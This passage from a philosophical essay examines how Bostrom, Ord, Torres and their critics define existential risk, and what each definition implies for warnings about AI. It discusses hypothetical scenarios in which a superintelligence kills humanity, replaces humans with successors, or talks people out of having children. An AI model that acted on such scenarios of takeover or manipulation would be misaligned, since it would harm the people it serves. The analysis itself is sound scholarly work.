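The Earth-only sum also assumes that humanity survives for the whole billion years. Bostrom expects a mature civilization to be much safer than ours because it would have colonies on other worlds, superintelligent advice, and fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. Without that protection, at a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity could expect to last about ten thousand years, and a billion people at a time would live 10¹¹ lives. The reduction Bostrom imagines would then be worth a thousand lives rather than a hundred million, which is still a lot for so small a change.

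Bostrom also gives reasons that don't depend on adding up lives. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases ethics in this area on a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast shared project. That project includes a more just and peaceful society, the search for knowledge, the arts, and our hopes for our grandchildren. Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many people's strong preferences, and that we may owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they left us. He also mentions religious objections to destroying God's creation, and argues that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one no less so, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

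These arguments make a good case against extinction, and none of them requires anyone to want a posthuman future. They are much weaker as arguments against stagnation. A peaceful society with modest technology could continue most of Adams's project, except perhaps the endless growth of scientific knowledge. It would not break the chain of generations or kill anyone. Bostrom acknowledges that moral theories may differ substantially over how bad an existential catastrophe is, and cites James Lenman, who thinks it largely doesn't matter when humankind dies out, provided it isn't too soon.

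Bostrom also appeals to democracy, arguing that most of the world's population would plausibly come to favor policies that reduce existential risk after reasonable deliberation. The critics would ask which risks he means. A majority for preventing nuclear war or engineered plagues is easy to imagine. But as Cremer and Kemp point out, nobody knows how many people accept the transhumanist premises, so it is unclear whether a majority would consider a stalled society a catastrophe.

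### Keeping options open

Bostrom's most promising argument is that we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and perhaps can't yet even imagine the best outcomes. We should therefore preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to recognize value and steer toward it. He imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that seemed best but turned out to be dismally flawed. In a note, he adds that humanity should ideally also acquire the means to end its own existence, in the unlikely event that long and careful deliberation favored it. He would hardly say this if he wanted only to guarantee a posthuman utopia.

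This argument gives people who dislike the idea of posthumanity a reason to care about existential risk as well. They might be wrong, and so might the transhumanists, and an irreversible mistake would be bad in either case. Balwit's defense of longtermism relies on a similar idea.

But besides keeping existing options open, Bostrom wants humanity to reach a state with "far greater intelligence, knowledge, and sounder judgment," much better global coordination and far greater technological capabilities, with its values intact or improved. The first of these comes close to his 2002 description of posthumans, though better institutions or advice from machines might achieve it without altering brains. Still, he compares humanity to a rocket in midair, which can't hover for long and whose best course is to keep burning fuel until it escapes Earth's gravity. He concludes that humanity should maximize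 its chance of someday reaching technological maturity in a way that is not dismally and irremediably flawed.

The premises don't quite support that conclusion. If we don't know what is valuable, we have good reason not to close off technological maturity forever, but it doesn't follow that we have to reach it. A society that kept the knowledge and freedom to advance, but chose not to in every generation until its end, would have given up no option, yet Bostrom would have to call its history permanent stagnation. He could reply that such a society would be risking its survival, and that more capable people would have more options to choose from. Both are reasonable grounds for wanting advanced technology, but they don't follow from option value alone.

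Bostrom also recognizes that technology can destroy options. A civilization may be doomed if it acquires certain capabilities before it has enough insight and coordination, and the quickest route to technological maturity may not be the best one. Someone could accept his argument and still want to delay a dangerous technology for a long time, but not to give up advanced technology for good.

In practice this may matter less than the critics suppose. Bostrom thought in 2002 that crunches were much less likely than bangs, so under his scheme most effort would go into preventing disasters that anyone would want to prevent. But he added that crunches would deserve a closer look if economic and technological development slowed substantially, and Torres has called for such a slowdown. Shrieks also involve posthumanity. Bostrom gave them a "substantial probability," and identifying one requires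 knowing which posthuman worlds are desirable.

### A transhumanist who finds Bostrom too cautious

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, attacks Bostrom from the opposite side. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he explains the "proactionary principle," which holds that people do better to embrace risk as an opportunity than to fear it. Fuller and a coauthor present the principle as a foundation for transhumanism in their book *The Proactionary Imperative*, which David and Meredith review under the same title.

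In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Fuller calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit." He complains that Bostrom concentrates on preventing the worst and neglects what radical change might make possible. Fuller prefers the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who planned for life after a nuclear war and speculated that genetic mutations would make people more tolerant of human diversity. Fuller thinks success in the face of existential risk depends largely on whether people, perhaps of the next generation, come to see the changes as positive overall.

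Fuller is wrong to say that Bostrom refuses to consider that being human might not require the body of *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom's 2013 definition of humanity had already allowed for that possibility.

The complaint still counts against simply equating existential risk with transhumanism. A committed transhumanist saw the concept as an obstacle, because someone who takes it seriously has a reason to delay the technologies transhumanists want. Torres can reply that Fuller and Bostrom disagree about how much danger to accept on the way to a posthuman future, but hardly at all about whether to pursue one. Torres describes the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists in the same way, and the description fits this case rather well. But people who don't want a posthuman future still have to live with the technologies, and for them the amount of danger may be the more pressing issue.

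## Which futures each definition counts, and what that means for warnings about AI

The four definitions in this dispute agree about some futures but not others. The narrowest covers only the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. The others are Bostrom's 2002 definition, his 2013 definition, and Ord's. In the table, "yes" means that the future is an existential catastrophe under the given definition, and an asterisk means that the answer depends on a value judgment.

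| Future | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* only | Bostrom 2002 | Bostrom 2013 | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing follows | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes |
| AI successors with valuable lives replace humans | Yes | Unclear* | No, unless they waste most of the possible value* | Probably not* |
| AI successors without consciousness replace humans | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* |
| A comfortable human society stays near today's technology until Earth becomes uninhabitable | Not until the very end | Yes | Yes | Disputed* |
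| A nuclear war kills most people but civilization recovers | No | No | No | No |

A future in which everyone dies and nothing follows is a catastrophe under all four definitions. (The asterisk marks Bostrom's 2002 assumption that being alive is not worse than not existing.) Most people who hear that AI might kill us all probably imagine this future, and for them the choice of definition makes no difference.

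The definitions also agree about the nuclear war. It could kill seven billion people and still not be an existential catastrophe, as long as the survivors rebuilt civilization. But nobody could be sure beforehand that they would, so in 2002 Bostrom counted all-out nuclear war as an existential risk, though not a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan. By 2013 he held that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why the survivors would never recover.

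### Successors and stagnation

If AI successors with valuable lives replaced us, that would be a catastrophe under the extinction-only definition. Under the 2013 definition, the machines are part of "humanity" and can be technologically mature, so their future would be a catastrophe only if they wasted most of the value they could have created. Ord's definition probably leads to the same result, since Ord doesn't mean "humanity" to exclude our successors, but readers would still have to decide whether machines that pushed us aside count as "humanity".

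It is unclear whether Bostrom's 2002 definition counts the replacement of humans by machines as an existential catastrophe, because his wording and his examples suggest different answers. Under a literal reading of the wording, intelligent life from Earth would continue. Yet he lists a superintelligence that annihilates humankind as a "bang", one of his categories of existential risk, even though the superintelligence survives. It is also unclear whether the machines would be posthumans, since he describes posthumans as something we might become.

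Taken literally, none of the three wider definitions depends on how humans disappeared. The machines might have killed everyone, or people might have died of old age without having children and left the planet to the machines.

If the successors have no consciousness, all four definitions lead to the same answer for different reasons. Under the narrow one, the reason is that humans are gone, and under the others it is that nobody is left to enjoy what the machines produce. The second reason assumes that only conscious beings matter. Most people would accept that assumption, but they might not know whether the successors were conscious. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI, notes that whether better algorithms alone could produce consciousness is still an open question in the philosophy of mind.

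The definitions differ most on the comfortable society. Under the extinction-only definition, no existential catastrophe occurs for about a billion years, until the brightening sun makes Earth uninhabitable. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, the society is stagnating all along, and its extinction would count as "premature" even after a billion years.

In a note, Bostrom says one reason to worry about stagnation is that a stagnant humanity might be unable to leave Earth before it ends. People who care only about survival can accept this reason. But it supports developing only enough technology to live elsewhere, which is much less than technological maturity, and they would have hundreds of millions of years to start. Under Ord's definition, whether such a future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential it would fulfill, and people will disagree about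 that.

### What Torres thinks would be bad about extinction

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) centers on the difference between extinction with and without successors. Torres imagines a superintelligence that kills everyone on Earth within a week. Torres doubts this will happen, but uses the case to ask what exactly would be bad about it.

Torres separates going extinct from being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only going extinct can be bad, because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, the absence of future people, art, science or happiness is bad as well. Pro-extinctionists usually agree that killing everyone would be terrible, but they think a world without people would be better than one with them. People in all three camps will therefore usually agree that a disaster gets worse as it kills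 more people, until the last person dies. At that point, the situation stops getting worse on the first view, suddenly becomes much worse on the second, and gets better on the third.

The views differ more clearly if the superintelligence instead uses good arguments to convince everyone not to have children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist sees nothing bad in this, while a further-loss theorist may see an enormous tragedy.

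Torres holds an equivalence view, "with some qualifications," and still considers a violent extinction the worst possible catastrophe. More than eight billion people would die, and those who knew that humanity was ending might feel a despair that other disasters don't cause. This is a strong reason to prevent AI from killing everyone, and it doesn't depend on humanity's potential. A person can therefore reject Bostrom's concept and still take the most common warning about AI seriously.

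Torres then returns to a problem from the 2015 essay. If a superintelligence killed us all and lived on, Bostrom's definition of "humanity" would include it, so "human extinction" would not have occurred. Torres says we might still call this a horrible catastrophe, more like genocide than the murder of everyone. Two people could agree that we must avoid human extinction even while one of them was working to build the beings that would replace us.

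Torres is right about the word "extinction", but a future that doesn't count as extinction can still be an existential catastrophe. If the superintelligence that killed everyone had worthless goals, its future would be a flawed realization under Bostrom's 2013 scheme. The killing would not count as an existential catastrophe only if the killers went on to live valuable lives. In that case the critics have a good point, because eight billion murders would not change how the outcome is classified. Bostrom could condemn the murders only on other grounds.

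Torres's own position is less clear when nobody dies by force. Torres objects to what the physicist Max Tegmark has called "digital eugenics", in connection with a paper that, according to Bareis and colleagues, recommends building humanoid robots as "heirs" to carry on the best of our species. If people freely had no children and left the world to such heirs, an equivalence view would offer little reason to object. Torres also has some sympathy for a further-loss view called "humanism", which might give Torres one. But Torres would then be saying that something valuable is lost when *Homo sapiens* ends, even if nobody suffers.

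### Whether the origin of the term settles its meaning

The transhumanist origin of "existential risk" matters for today's warnings only to the extent that later speakers still rely on the original definition.

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace the history of research on existential risk up to 2020 and divide it into three waves.

The first wave began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and combined transhumanism with total utilitarianism. The second came with effective altruism and longtermism. Its members mostly wanted to do as much good as possible, and they had no prior commitment to transhumanism. Some worried about futures full of suffering, which could be terrible even if humanity became posthuman and technologically mature.

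Researchers in the third wave came partly from fields such as disaster studies and earth science. They study how failures spread through food supplies, ecosystems and governments, and many reject the goal of maximizing future value. Karin Kuhlemann, for example, thinks an existential catastrophe would be bad because of the harm to "living, breathing human beings," not because of the lost future. On that view, extinction is not much worse morally than a nuclear war that kills most people. Many in this wave speak of human extinction or the collapse of civilization. Others prefer the term "global catastrophic risk", which one definition applies to events that would kill about 10% of the world's population or do comparable damage.

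This history is evidence against the claim that everyone who studies existential risk is defending a posthuman future. But Beard and Torres stress that the later waves didn't replace the earlier ones. They call Bostrom's 2002 definition "perhaps the most canonical", and estimate that a large portion of researchers in the field, maybe a significant majority, were effective altruists with longtermist convictions.

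Writers also still repeat the critics' reading, sometimes inaccurately. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, writes that Bostrom's 2002 essay defines existential risk as a failure to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. The 2002 essay doesn't define it as either failure, and the term "technological maturity" comes from the 2013 paper.

### Warnings about survival

Prominent public warnings about AI have mostly been about survival. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement comparing the "risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated that phrase in a speech to the European Parliament. Torres quotes two similar warnings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's "continued existence,"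 and Yudkowsky argued in *Time* in 2023 that if anyone built such a machine under present conditions, everyone would most likely die.

Yudkowsky also hopes that humanity will reach the stars, but readers don't have to share that hope or know Bostrom's four classes to be alarmed by the prospect of everyone dying.

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause in AI training is even harder to reconcile with the critics' reading. In it, the institute raised the prospect of nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us," and treated replacement itself as the danger. Under Bostrom's 2013 definition, replacement by machines would not be an existential catastrophe if the machines' lives were good enough.

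Wording alone can't show what every signatory meant, though. Bareis and colleagues list Bostrom among the notable signers of the two 2023 appeals, and he may well have had his own definition in mind. They also found him to be a key figure in the academic papers they reviewed, where some authors adopt his concern for humanity's potential and for all possible future generations. The wider sense is therefore more common in the research literature than the public warnings suggest.

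### Bostrom on the people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom weighs a chance of annihilation against the benefits of superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. If all goes well, he assumes, rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

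(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If success meant 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

The acceptable risk in the model is much lower when waiting is possible. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch by Bostrom's formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That would take a little over nine years from a starting risk of 50%. In his more elaborate models, the best strategy is often to move quickly toward the technology and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

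The statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears being killed in an AI apocalypse before turning 65, calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent. Critics of transhumanism will also dislike much about a plan that risks everyone's life for the chance of rejuvenation. But Bostrom bases his argument on the interests of people who already exist, not on the concept of existential risk. He sets aside the "impersonal" perspective, which includes possible future generations. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk was part of the original plan but "might never get done."

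Bostrom recalls from his earlier work that, from the impersonal perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make an existential catastrophe less likely. Concern for humanity's long-term potential is therefore a reason to wait, while the reason to hurry is concern for people alive today. Critics usually fear the opposite, that people who care about a vast future will be reckless with present lives.

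In 2002 Bostrom connected existential risk with the deaths of people now alive, in the passage about a posthuman transition eighty years away. He left open whether a desirable future must include those people. If he had said it must, the passage would be excellent evidence that "existential risk" can mean reaching utopia too late for them. In 2026 he again gives special weight to people now alive, as one perspective among several, but he treats their deaths from aging as individual mortality, separate from existential risk.

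The 2026 paper still has a trace of the wider sense. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong, including a short moratorium that hardens into a permanent ban, so that nobody ever gets the benefits of superintelligence. He doesn't call this an existential catastrophe there, but it would be one under his 2013 definition if the ban kept humanity from ever reaching technological maturity. Someone who uses "existential risk" to mean only extinction could regard the same ban as a success.
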